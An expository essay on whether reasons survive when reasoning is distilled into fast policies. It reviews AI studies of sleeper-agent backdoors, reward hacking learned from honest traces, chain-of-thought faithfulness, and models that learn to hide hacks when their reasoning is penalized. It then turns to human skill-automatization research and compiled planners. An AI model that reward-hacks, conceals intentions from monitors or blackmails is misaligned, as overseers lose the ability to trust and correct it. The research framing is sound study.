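*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a later replication with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. In every version, the backdoor responses repeated the phrase a random number of times between 30 and 100. Only the normal responses differed. In the distilled versions, Llama wrote them after reasoning that the researchers then deleted, and in the others it wrote them without reasoning.

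The team tried to remove each backdoor by training on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers written in the style of a pirate. Adam and SOAP are optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a network's parameters during training.

| Model | Deleted reasoning behind the normal responses | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | yes | Adam | mostly gone | gone |
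| Llama 70B | no | Adam | still there | gone |
| Llama 70B | yes | SOAP | still there | gone |
| Llama 8B | yes | Adam | still there | mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | no | Adam | still there | still there |

With the Adam optimizer, distilled reasoning made the backdoor easier to remove in both the 8B and 70B models, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. Training length may partly explain the 70B result, because the model without reasoning trained on 181 million tokens and its counterpart on 136 million, and the team found that longer training generally makes a backdoor more robust. In the 8B pair, however, the model without reasoning trained on far fewer tokens (37 million compared with 127 million), and its backdoor was still harder to remove.

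Changing the optimizer reversed the result for ordinary answers in the 70B model. Even then, the backdoor may not have been fully removed, because it came back when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again. The replication also differed from the original in using Llama, which had already received safety training, and the team doesn't know which optimizer Anthropic used. It therefore doesn't claim that the original result was wrong.

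These experiments show that deleted reasoning may affect how a model trained on the remaining text behaves, but they don't show that the model learned the reasoning. Persistence is also a poor test for a motive, because a behavior can survive training either because it serves an aim or because it has become a habit. In the experiments with rats, continued lever pressing was the sign of habit. A better test would look for behavior we would expect only if the model had the motive. For example, the distilled model might hide its backdoor whenever a new cue suggested that training was still going on, even if the trigger was present.

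### Honest answers and talk of cheating

In 2025, another team asked whether a model could learn to cheat from reasoning that never led to cheating. The behavior in question was *reward hacking*, which means getting a high score through a loophole instead of doing the task. The experiment had three steps:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, solved short programming problems. Each came with several test cases, one of which was wrong. The prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special code for the wrong one, and it did so in 28% of its responses.
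2. The researchers took ten responses per problem and kept only honest solutions. They used a language model as a judge, inspected the data by hand and removed two or three cheating solutions that the judge had missed. This left 146 examples.
3. They trained GPT-4o-mini on these examples, including the written reasoning, but deleted the instruction to pass the tests at any cost.

After training, the model cheated more often on new problems of the same kind, although every solution in its training data was honest. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, training on the same examples made the model cheat less.

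The written reasoning probably explains much of this. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. In one example, it had to write a function that returns the largest of three numbers. In its reasoning, it proposed returning the first number in some cases to satisfy the faulty test, but its code returned the largest. Training therefore reinforced the plan to cheat along with the honest solution. Most traces were less suspicious, and seven out of ten in a random sample looked innocent.

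Another possible explanation is *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output through statistical patterns that a reader wouldn't notice. This usually works best when both started as the same model, so the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's examples. After training without the instruction, GPT-4o cheated more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less. Every model cheated more after training without the instruction than after training with it. Patterns specific to GPT-4o-mini therefore can't be the whole explanation, but they may have contributed, since the effect was strongest in that model.

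The comparison between the two kinds of training has a weakness, because pairing honest solutions with an instruction to cheat teaches a model to disregard the instruction. That could reduce cheating for reasons unrelated to the traces. The increases in cheating by GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o over their own starting rates are better evidence. The most useful next experiment would be to train a model on the honest code alone. If cheating did not increase, the written reasoning would be the likely cause of the earlier increases.

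The trained models still wrote out their reasoning during evaluation, so the experiment doesn't show that a deleted reason survived. It suggests that a model trained to reason about the tests more often will act on that reasoning more often. This would explain why GPT-4.1 improved. It already cheated often, so training on honest solutions could have affected it more than training on additional talk of tests.

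The same mismatch between prompts can also reduce cheating. In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, a follow-up, models wrote responses under prompts that discouraged misbehavior, then trained on those responses under prompts that permitted it. This kept them from learning behaviors such as writing special-case code to pass incorrect tests.

Good reasoning can likewise be useful when it ends in a wrong answer. In an experiment from *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on 1,000 traces worked much better than training on only the 421 that reached the right answer. The researchers attribute this to habits in the traces, such as breaking a problem into parts and correcting errors. But the full set also had more than twice as many examples and more long attempts at difficult problems, so these habits may not explain all of the improvement.

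### Learning to predict an explanation

A stronger test would use actions that fit several reasons equally well, then check whether a written explanation determines which reason the model follows. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) ran this test on agents trained by reinforcement learning in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. Each agent had to find the odd one out among four objects in a simulated room. A program generated a short explanation, and the agent learned to predict it as an extra output. The agent never received explanations as input, so it could act without them after training.

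In training, one object was unique in color, shape and texture at once, so an agent could earn the reward by paying attention to any of these features, just as two rules fit every row of the corridor table. In the test, one object had a unique color, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained without explanations tended to choose by color, the easiest feature to learn. Agents trained with explanations that mentioned only one feature chose by that feature more than 85% of the time. The rewards did not favor that feature, so the preference came from the explanations.

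Explanations also helped agents learn the tasks. In a three-dimensional version of the ordinary task, agents with explanations succeeded over 90% of the time, while those without did little better than chance. In another version, only one feature mattered in each episode, and the agent had to find out which. It could use a magic wand to change objects during the first three trials, and a correct choice in the fourth earned a reward ten times as large. Only agents trained with explanations learned to experiment.

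In the procedure-cloning experiments, a side task of this kind did not help networks in large mazes. The results may differ because those networks had to predict the stages of a long search, while Lampinen's agents had to predict a fact immediately useful for choosing an object.

These results show that a reason given only in words can change a fast policy's behavior after the words are removed. But the reason here is a feature of an object ("this one has a unique shape"), not a consequence of choosing it. Lampinen and colleagues didn't change the goal after training, so we don't know whether the agents could have used the explanations to adapt to a new one.

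Anthropic reported a similar effect in language models. It first trained one model on documents that attributed a set of cheese preferences to a concern for affordability, and another on documents that attributed the same preferences to pro-American values. It then trained both models on identical examples of those preferences. In new situations, each model generalized toward the value its documents had described.

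In May 2026, Anthropic tested explanations on a more serious behavior, blackmail. When given the opportunity, a model initially blackmailed someone in 22% of cases. According to Clauday's summary, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses reduced this to 15%, while training on the same responses with ethical deliberation added reduced it to 3%. The figures don't show whether the model had absorbed the reasons or did better because it had learned to deliberate in writing before acting.

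Anthropic found that demonstrations of good behavior were often not enough, and that its best methods included teaching Claude to explain why some actions are better than others. It also warned that an intervention can lower measured misconduct without improving results on separate audits. A drop from 22% to 3% on one test is therefore weak evidence that the model's motives have changed in general.

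### Keeping the reasoning and removing the rules

Internalization usually keeps the prompt and removes the reasoning. *Deliberative alignment*, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2024, removes part of the prompt and keeps the reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Researchers collect harmless and harmful requests and label each with a safety category.
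2. A strong reasoning model receives each request together with the written policy for its category. It writes out its reasoning and then a response.
3. The researchers delete the policy from the prompt and filter out poor examples.
4. A student model learns to produce the reasoning and the response from the request alone. Reinforcement learning often follows.

The policies can contain reasons as well as rules. In *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of the method, each policy states an objective for its category and gives rules for responding. For instance, the researchers classified a request for a deceptive email that would steal banking details as a privacy matter and gave the reasoning model the privacy policy. They produced 41,000 combinations of request, category and policy.

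The student no longer sees the policy, so anything it uses from the policy must come from its parameters. It still writes out its reasoning for each request, and could in principle apply a rule to a case that the training examples didn't cover. According to *Contemplative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the original method improved resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training, and reduced unnecessary refusals.

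Pathmanathan and Huang tested the method's limits with seven teachers and six students of various sizes, some of the students larger than their teachers. Larger teachers gave safer responses but didn't reliably produce safer students. Students sometimes gave unsafe answers even after learning to write safety reasoning, and many of these answers still included reasoning. The researchers then sampled eight responses to each harmful request. For a significant fraction of the requests that had drawn an unsafe answer, more than half of the eight responses were safe, so the students could evidently answer these requests safely but didn't do so consistently.

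The researchers trace the unsafe answers to the student's original model, before the safety training. They compared the two versions by running the same response through both and measuring the similarity of their final activations:

similarity = (h_new · h_old) / (‖h_new‖ ‖h_old‖)

Here h_new and h_old are the trained and original models' activation vectors for the last token. Unsafe responses tended to have higher similarity, which suggests training had changed the model's processing less in those cases. The researchers then had the student write eight responses and chose the one with the lowest similarity. This reduced the rate of successful attacks by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, and by 22% to 48% after reinforcement learning.

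The method gives some support to the idea that old habits remain underneath the new reasoning. But training on refusals would make refusals especially unlike the original model's output, so choosing the least similar response may favor refusals whatever caused the unsafe responses. Before reinforcement learning, this selection also lowered scores by an average of 7.6% on grade-school math and 11.4% on a broad test of knowledge.

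### Did the stated reason cause the action?

With any of these methods, if the reason written in a trace didn't cause the teacher's action, a student can't learn the real reason by learning to write the trace.

There is good evidence that a model can settle on an answer before it writes its reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that could predict a model's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. Steering the activations along the directions the probes found could change the answer, and the model then wrote reasoning for the new, incorrect one. Sometimes it invented false premises that supported the answer, and sometimes it gave true premises that the answer didn't follow from.

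Models more often settle on an answer in advance when the question is easy. In experiments from *Reasoning Theater* (2026), probes could predict the answers to relatively easy knowledge questions near the start of the reasoning, long before the text indicated them. On difficult science questions, the probes were much less accurate at first and improved gradually as the reasoning continued. Written reasoning is therefore more likely to contribute to the answer when the question is hard. Jia and Mu found the same pattern in their experiments with planted errors.

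However, being able to predict a model's answer early doesn't prove that the model has already decided on it. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) points out that a probe may detect what the model is about to write next instead of its final answer. If the model is about to write "Option B seems plausible", its activations could point to B even if it later chooses C. This objection applies less to the steering experiment, because the intervention changed the final answer.

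According to *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), models can give plausible reasons for answers that depend on a systematic bias, even when the prompts are ordinary questions without any tampering. Models trained to reason at length did this less often.

A model's written reasoning can leave out some influences more often than others. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. It acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. If a student model were trained on such traces, many of its examples would rely on a helpful hint, but almost none of those would acknowledge it.

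*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these hint experiments can be misleading. In a typical one, researchers add a claim to the prompt that a Stanford professor favors a certain answer, then check whether a model that switches to that answer mentions the professor. A trace that leaves out the hint is incomplete but not necessarily false, because it can still describe other steps that affected the answer. A trace can also mention the hint when the hint had no influence.

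A more direct test is to remove the reasoning and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, turn this into a score called *necessity*. If p is the probability of the answer after the reasoning and q is its probability without any, then

necessity = (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q)

The score is 0 if the reasoning makes no difference and approaches 1 if the answer becomes almost impossible without it. It can exaggerate small differences when the model is nearly certain. If removing the reasoning lowers the answer's probability from 99% to 95%, the score is 0.67, while a fall from 50% to 10% gives only 0.54. Liu and colleagues compare each model's scores with those of a healthy baseline, which should reduce the problem.

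In another test, they replace the reasoning with text of the same length about an unrelated task. This matters because a model can use the extra forward passes for calculation whatever the words mean. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on math problems with swapped traces always wrote reasoning that belonged to another problem, yet it correctly answered 82% of problems of a familiar length. Models trained on the right traces did far better on longer problems, so the content mattered for generalization. But as problems got longer, more of their correct answers came with invalid traces, from 0.5% in problems with 15 operations to 31.6% in problems with 23.

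A written reason can fail a necessity test and still influence a student that trains on it. Some of the explanations in Lampinen's experiments appeared only after the agent had chosen, so they couldn't have caused that choice, but predicting them still shaped later choices. The traces in the 2025 coding experiment mentioned tests without leading to a cheating solution, but the model trained on them cheated more. Training on a rationalization could even make the student act for the stated reason, even if its teacher never had. When color, shape and texture all predicted the reward, an explanation that mentioned only shape led the agent to choose by shape.

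### What happens when training penalizes the written reasons

Developers might try to remove bad motives by penalizing a model for writing them down. In October 2026, Google gave an example of how this can go wrong. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model gave no indication of in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

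If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks the model mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80. On that assumption, the model still disclosed most of its hacks but used far fewer of the terms Google was counting.

In a comparable Google run where the penalty no longer depended on the written reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains Google's policy of not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, which this example supports. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work at OpenAI in which models penalized for "bad thoughts" similarly learned to hide their intentions and kept misbehaving.

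The reasoning may also become harder to read even if training does not deliberately penalize it. OpenAI has found that models increasingly reason about how someone might be grading or monitoring them as training goes on, and warns that they may stop writing this reasoning legibly. Even when it is legible, OpenAI considers it hard to tell whether a model is concerned with oversight for its own sake or as a means to another end.

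## What happens to reasons when people automatize a skill?

People also turn deliberate choices into quick ones through practice. In this process, called *automatization*, slow and effortful performance becomes fast and needs little attention. Psychologists have studied how automatization affects flexibility, memory and the explanations people give for what they do.

### A formula that hides a shorter one

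In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked volunteers to measure out amounts of water with three unmarked jars. In one problem, which Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, describe, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal is 100. The solver fills the largest jar, pours off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once, then fills the 3-unit jar from it twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

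With jars A, B and C, the formula for measuring out the goal amount is B − A − 2C. After five problems that all required this formula, the volunteers got one with jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a goal of 20. The formula still works, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but 23 − 3 = 20 takes only one step. According to *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008), over 80% of the volunteers missed the shorter method.

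Luchins then set a problem that the formula could not solve. *The water jar problem (Luchins, 1942)*, a classroom version of the task, ends with such a problem, in which the jars hold 28, 76 and 3 units and the goal is 25. The formula gives 42, while 28 − 3 gives the right answer. Among people who had practiced the formula, 64% failed this type of problem, compared with 5% of a control group who had not practiced it. Psychologists call this the *Einstellung effect*, after the German word for a mental set.

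In the corridor with the key and the door, a policy could fetch a useless key because it had no information about the exit. Luchins's volunteers, however, still knew their goal and could check whether an answer met it. Many said the last problem had no solution, so they must have noticed that the formula failed, but practice had interfered with their search for another method.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, tested this with 81 students, who solved between 0 and 40 practice problems. The table shows how many then used the short method on two problems where either method worked, how many solved a problem that required the short method, and how many used the short method on two more where either worked.

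| Practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short method on both problems, before | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the problem that required it | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Short method on both problems, after | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

After ten practice problems, no one used the short method at first, but everyone found it when no other method would work. They could have found it earlier but hadn't looked for it. After 40 practice problems, more than half failed to find it even when no other method would work.

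Automatization probably doesn't explain the whole effect. The groups were small, but use of the short method dropped sharply after a single practice problem, which is too little practice to make anything automatic. *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* offers the alternative explanation that people can be rigid even while they are planning, because it takes effort to represent a task's details and to switch between representations.

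### Chess masters and a familiar checkmate

Five practice problems are too few to make someone an expert, so Bilalić and colleagues tested chess players with years of experience. They showed each player a position and asked for the shortest way to win. One solution was a *smothered mate* in five moves, a famous pattern in which a player sacrifices the queen to make an opposing piece block its own king's escape. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The researchers also made a version with a black bishop on a different square, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the three-move checkmate.

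| Players | Found the shorter mate when the smothered mate was possible | Found it when the smothered mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A club players | not tested | 63% |
| Class B club players | not tested | 13% |
| Class C club players | not tested | 0% |

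The familiar solution made the experts perform like players rated about 600 points lower, who would normally score about 3% against them. Other experts badly underestimated the effect, predicting that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate.

Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The players who failed spent about as long looking as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds, so a lack of effort doesn't explain the difference.

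In a further experiment, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tracked players' eye movements (*Why good thoughts block better ones*, 2008). The players said they were looking for a better solution, but their eyes kept returning to the squares involved in the one they had already found. The effect also lasted after the familiar solution was gone. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that experts took an average of 78 seconds to find the shorter mate in the altered position if they had seen the original first, and 37 seconds if they had not.

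Bilalić and colleagues attribute the strongest players' better results largely to knowledge. A grandmaster has met the less familiar pattern more often, so it comes to mind within a few seconds. The results suggest that more expertise can bring more flexibility, but if this explanation is right, grandmasters may simply have a larger stock of habits.

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing whether players understood the reason for a rule. It used three positions from one line of play and twelve players who specialized in it:

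1. In the opening position of the series, Black's best plan was to advance a pawn to g5.
2. In the next, White's bishop stood on e2 instead of d3, which made that plan bad.
3. In the last, the bishop was still on e2, but a white knight had moved from d4 to b3, which made the plan good again.

All twelve players solved the first two positions. In the last position, someone who had learned only "don't advance the pawn when the bishop is on e2" would go wrong, but someone who had worked out why the bishop mattered could see that the reason no longer applied. Four of the five grandmasters found the right plan there, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most players mentioned the plan but dismissed it. The best players were also dissatisfied with the alternatives, so they went back and examined it more closely. With so few players, this result is only suggestive, and it can't show whether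 the grandmasters remembered the reason or worked it out again at the board.

Experts are also better at resisting a familiar move when it is clearly bad. Sheridan and Reingold (2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*. In a problem where the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. In three problems where it was a blunder, no expert chose it and most novices avoided it. The familiar move still drew their attention at first, but they gradually looked elsewhere. The Einstellung effect is therefore strongest when the habitual answer works well enough that nothing prompts people to doubt it.

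### From facts to rules

The psychologist John Anderson developed one of the main theories of how practice changes thinking. In his theory, a beginner starts with facts, such as instructions and worked examples, and uses general-purpose rules to apply them step by step. Practice turns this process into specific rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action". Anderson calls this change *proceduralization*.

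Taatgen and Lee (2003), in *Production Compilation*, give an example from a simulated air traffic control task. A beginner who has to land a plane starts with two facts:

- To land a plane, look at Hold Level 1 (an area of the screen that lists planes ready to land).
- Hold Level 1 is at the bottom left of the screen.

General rules retrieve the instruction, then retrieve the location, then move the eyes. After practice, one rule does all of this:

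- IF you have to land a plane, THEN look at the bottom left of the screen.

The new rule doesn't mention Hold Level 1. If a designer moved that area to the top right, a controller following the rule would look in the wrong place. But in Anderson's theory, the facts used to build the rule remain in memory, so the controller may still be able to work out where to look, although the facts become harder to retrieve if they go unused.

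*Skill Acquisition* (Anderson, 1985) reviews evidence for this account. As people practice, they stop repeating the instructions to themselves. They also make fewer errors from forgetting something partway through, because the rule already contains what they used to hold in mind.

Practice at giving reasons doesn't necessarily help people choose actions. In one experiment, people spent ten days practicing how to justify the steps of finished logical proofs, but they hardly got better at producing proofs. The experiment had very few participants, and their proofs were judged informally. In a more thorough experiment with the programming language LISP, students' accuracy at working out the results of expressions rose from 58% to 85% over four days. Their accuracy at writing expressions that would give a stated result rose only from 71% to 74%, although both tasks rely on the same facts about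 the language. In Anderson's theory, practice builds separate rules for each use of a fact.

Learning why a method works can also be a slow way to acquire the skill. Anderson describes an experiment on *recursive* programs, which solve a problem by calling themselves on smaller versions of it. Students who had read how the computer evaluates such programs took 85 minutes to write four of them, compared with 57 minutes for students who had read how to construct them.

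### How Soar builds a rule from its own reasoning

Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985), in *Chunking in Soar*, describe a related way of learning in Soar, a computer program designed as a general model of thought. When Soar's rules don't determine what to do next, it sets up a subgoal and reasons about the choice. When it gets a result, it builds a *chunk*, a new rule that produces the same result in one step.

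Soar determines when the chunk should apply by tracing the reasoning backward from the result. It finds the rules that produced the result and collects the features of the original situation that those rules checked. These features become the chunk's conditions, and the chunk omits everything else.

Suppose Soar is on square 2 of the corridor, without the key and with the door shut. It reasons that the exit is behind the door, that the door needs the key, and that the key is to the left. A sound chunk would be:

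- IF the goal is to reach the exit, the exit is behind a shut door, you don't have the key and the key is to the left, THEN go left.

A chunk can preserve the conditions that a piece of reasoning depended on without preserving the reasoning. This one applies only where the argument for going left holds. The color of the walls played no part in that argument, so the chunk works in a corridor of any color. If the door is open, or if the goal changes to reaching a charging point, the chunk doesn't apply and Soar has to reason again.

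This works only if the trace captures everything the reasoning relied on. Early versions of Soar left out rules that merely ranked the options, on the assumption that ranking affected how quickly Soar found a result and not whether the result was right. Suppose Soar had considered both directions and a ranking rule had preferred left because the door was shut. The trace would skip that rule, and the chunk would become:

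- IF the goal is to reach the exit, you don't have the key and the key is to the left, THEN go left.

This chunk is *overgeneral* because it makes Soar fetch the key even when the door is already open. The original reasoning was correct, but the chunk that summarizes it omits a condition. The Soar manual describes a newer method that reduces the problems earlier versions had with generality and correctness.

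A rule can also be too general because the reasoning behind it never considered the condition that the rule leaves out. Taatgen and Lee describe a learner in a simulation who lands a DC-10 on the short runway, remembers that it worked, and does the same next time. With repetition, the learner forms a rule that sends every DC-10 to the short runway, even though a DC-10 can land there only in certain weather and ground conditions. Tracing the reasoning more carefully wouldn't reveal those conditions, because the learner relied on a past success without asking why it had succeeded.

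The learning mechanism in Anderson's original theory had a similar problem. It could produce faulty rules in so many ways that simulations could get stuck in endless loops or stop too early, and Anderson eventually abandoned it, partly for lack of evidence. The mechanism that replaced it, which Taatgen and Lee use, produces narrower rules. For example, someone who often adds 1, 2 and 3 may come to answer "6" at once without learning a rule for adding any three numbers in a single step.

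### Remembering the answer

In 1988 the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a different explanation, *instance theory*, in which automatic performance comes from remembering past answers. For example, a beginner asked which letter comes four places after C counts D, E, F, G. Each time the question comes up, the person stores another memory of the answer. From then on, counting and recall start together, and the person uses whichever answer comes first. The more memories the person has stored, the more likely it is that one will come to mind before the counting is done.

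Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules*, consider people's advantage on problems they have already seen some of the most compelling evidence that they come to recall stored answers. If they had instead learned a new rule for counting letters, it would help with any letter, not only on repeated problems.

The two theories differ on what happens to reasons. Under Anderson's, practice creates a new rule that may lack some of the conditions behind the original choice. Under Logan's, practice leaves the original method unchanged, but the person uses it less because memory is faster. Stored answers resemble the lookup table for the corridor, except that a person with no stored answer to a new question counts instead, while a network trained on the table would give an answer anyway.

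The chess experiments don't favor either theory, because a strong rule or one of many stored examples could bring the smothered mate to mind first.

### What experts can still say

In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, we can recognize a face among thousands without being able to say how. Polanyi also pointed out that cyclists keep their balance by steering toward the side on which they are falling, though few of them know this. Most never consciously used that principle, so an expert's inability to explain a skill doesn't prove that the expert once had an explanation and lost it through practice.

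In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr compared experienced golfers with novices. The experienced golfers gave fuller descriptions of how to putt in general, but they remembered less about a particular putt they had just made. Beilock and Carr called this poor memory for individual putts "expertise-induced amnesia". When they had to use an oddly shaped and weighted putter, the experienced golfers remembered much more, presumably because they had to pay attention again.

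Experts also leave out steps when they teach. In 2014, Sullivan and colleagues studied three surgeons who taught an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. The researchers compared each lesson with a full list of 46 steps, which they had compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the lessons left out 51% of the physical actions and 73% of the five decisions. In later interviews, the surgeons described 44% of all the steps without help and 66% after probing questions, so they evidently still knew many of the steps they had skipped. The sample was small, and a teacher may leave out a step because it seems obvious, but the omission is still a problem for students who can't work out the step themselves.

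The reasons experts do give for a choice may not be the real ones. In a 1977 article, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. No one gave position as the reason, and nearly everyone who was asked about it denied that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their choices by thinking of a plausible reason, without direct access to the cause.

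That experiment is only indirect evidence about skill, because the shoppers weren't using expertise and there was no difference in quality for them to find. Other psychologists, including Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, have argued that people report their thoughts more accurately when they think aloud as they work than when someone later asks them why they did something. But the chess players' eye movements show that people can also be wrong about what they are doing while they do it.

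### When the case is odd

Experts often do better when something forces them to stop relying on habit. Candidate masters found the shorter checkmate once the familiar one was impossible, and the golfers paid attention again when their putter felt wrong. Anderson describes geometry students who momentarily apply the wrong postulate but can explain their mistake when asked. This suggests they still had the knowledge behind the right choice but had failed to use it.

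Bilalić and colleagues cite a study of bridge in which experts had more trouble than novices with deep changes to the structure of the game, although they still played better overall. The experts had to unlearn procedures that novices had never acquired.

Experts who perform well in unusual cases may be working out new reasons rather than remembering their original ones. A surgeon who knows the patient's condition and the aim of an operation can justify a step without recalling what an instructor said about it years earlier. The new reason can guide the surgeon just as well, or better if the instructor's reason doesn't fit this patient. Asking experts to explain a familiar step can't distinguish memory from new reasoning, since both may produce the same explanation.

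This ability to reason again is the main difference between people and the compiled policies in games. A person with an automatic skill usually still knows the goal and many of the relevant facts, and can reason from them more slowly. A network trained only on a planner's moves never received the planner's reasoning, so it had none to lose. It is more like a surgeon's student who sees every action but hears only one or two of the five decisions, although the student can ask questions and already knows that the aim is to help the patient breathe.

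Soar also differs from these networks in building its rules from a record of its own reasoning. The record shows which conditions mattered, whereas a network trained on chosen moves has to infer them from examples.

The comparison is closer when a fast policy works with a slower process. A familiar checkmate directs a player's attention much as a network's priors direct a game search, and in both cases extra time helps little if it goes to the same few moves. A language model trained to answer immediately may also keep its ability to write out reasoning, as experts keep theirs. But something has to trigger the slower process. The golfers could feel that the putter was wrong, while a network in an unfamiliar situation outputs an action as usual unless its developers have given it a way to detect that the slower process is needed.

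## Must a good imitator of a planner represent what the planner wants?

A network trained only on a planner's moves never receives the planner's objective, but it might still learn it, because the objective explains the moves. The rules of chess, the definition of checkmate and a simple search program fit on a few pages, and together they determine a move in every position. Even ChessBench's billions of scored moves cover only a tiny fraction of those positions. A network can't store an answer for every situation, so if it matches the planner across a wide range of them, it must have learned something more compact than a table of answers. The planner's objective and a *world model*, which is information about what each action leads to, would be enough.

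For a similar reason, researchers often try to learn a person's objective instead of copying their actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) note in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an objective is usually much shorter to state than a policy and more robust, especially in planning tasks.

But a short description can take a long time to carry out. An exhaustive chess search is a short program that would never finish in practice, and a network has a fixed number of layers in which to choose each move. The network may therefore do better with a collection of shortcuts, even if they take longer to describe.

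### Circuits with no goal inside

Engineers have deliberately built policies that contain no objective. In the 1980s, planners were too slow for robots that had to react many times a second. *Goals as Parallel Program Specifications* (Kaelbling, 1988) describes Gapps, a language in which a programmer states a goal and gives rules for reducing it to simpler goals. A compiler turns the goal and rules into a list of conditions, each paired with an action, and then turns the list into a digital circuit. The circuit outputs the action for the first condition that is true.

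One of Kaelbling's examples is a robot that can push blocks and talk. Its goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into room 3 and to avoid bothering people. The robot pushes the block when it can. If the block is in a corner, where pushing it would mean hitting a wall, the robot asks someone to move it. All the reasoning about goals happens when the robot's program is compiled into a circuit, and the circuit only tests conditions. The priorities affect which conditions it tests first, but the circuit stores no list of goals that could be edited. To make avoiding bothering people the top priority, a programmer would have to change the original program and compile it again.

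Kaelbling's robots could still take orders, because the programmer could compile a standing goal of following commands, with a prepared response to each kind of command.

For the corridor, an even simpler circuit is enough: a single wire from a key sensor to the motor reproduces all six rows of the training table without representing the exit, the door or the agent's location. So an imitator can match the planner perfectly, at least on that training data, without representing the planner's objective.

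In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call a system an *optimizer* only if it searches through options and scores them by an objective represented inside it. Whether a system qualifies depends on how it works internally, so good results alone aren't enough. Their example is a bottle cap, which keeps water in the bottle because someone designed it to, but doesn't search for ways of doing so.

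### How large would the table have to be?

A wire is enough for six rows, but a robot in the real world faces far more situations. *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments* (Schoppers, 1987) proposes preparing for them in advance. A planner receives a goal and produces a *universal plan*, which specifies a reaction to every situation the planner anticipates. In one example, a robot stacks blocks while a baby wanders around knocking them over, and the plan already contains a response to whatever the baby does.

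Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning*, a 1989 article, objected that such plans would usually be too large. Suppose a robot has n on-off sensors, and every combination of readings can occur. That makes 2ⁿ situations. Even if the robot only has to decide whether to act, there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible plans. A circuit with g gates, each with two inputs, can be built in at most

16^g · (g + n)^(2g+1)

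ways. There are 16 types of gate, and each gate input, as well as the final output, can come from any of the g gates or n sensors. To have enough circuits for all the plans, g must grow roughly exponentially with n. By this formula, a typical plan needs about 31,000 gates with 20 sensors and about 20 million with 30.

However, a typical plan in this calculation is an arbitrary list of reactions, while a planner's choices have structure. Ginsberg accepted that some plans could be much smaller but saw no reason to expect this in general. In chess, for instance, moving one piece by one square can completely change the best move. In Ginsberg's test case, a robot had to stack nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", with over 362,880 possible situations.

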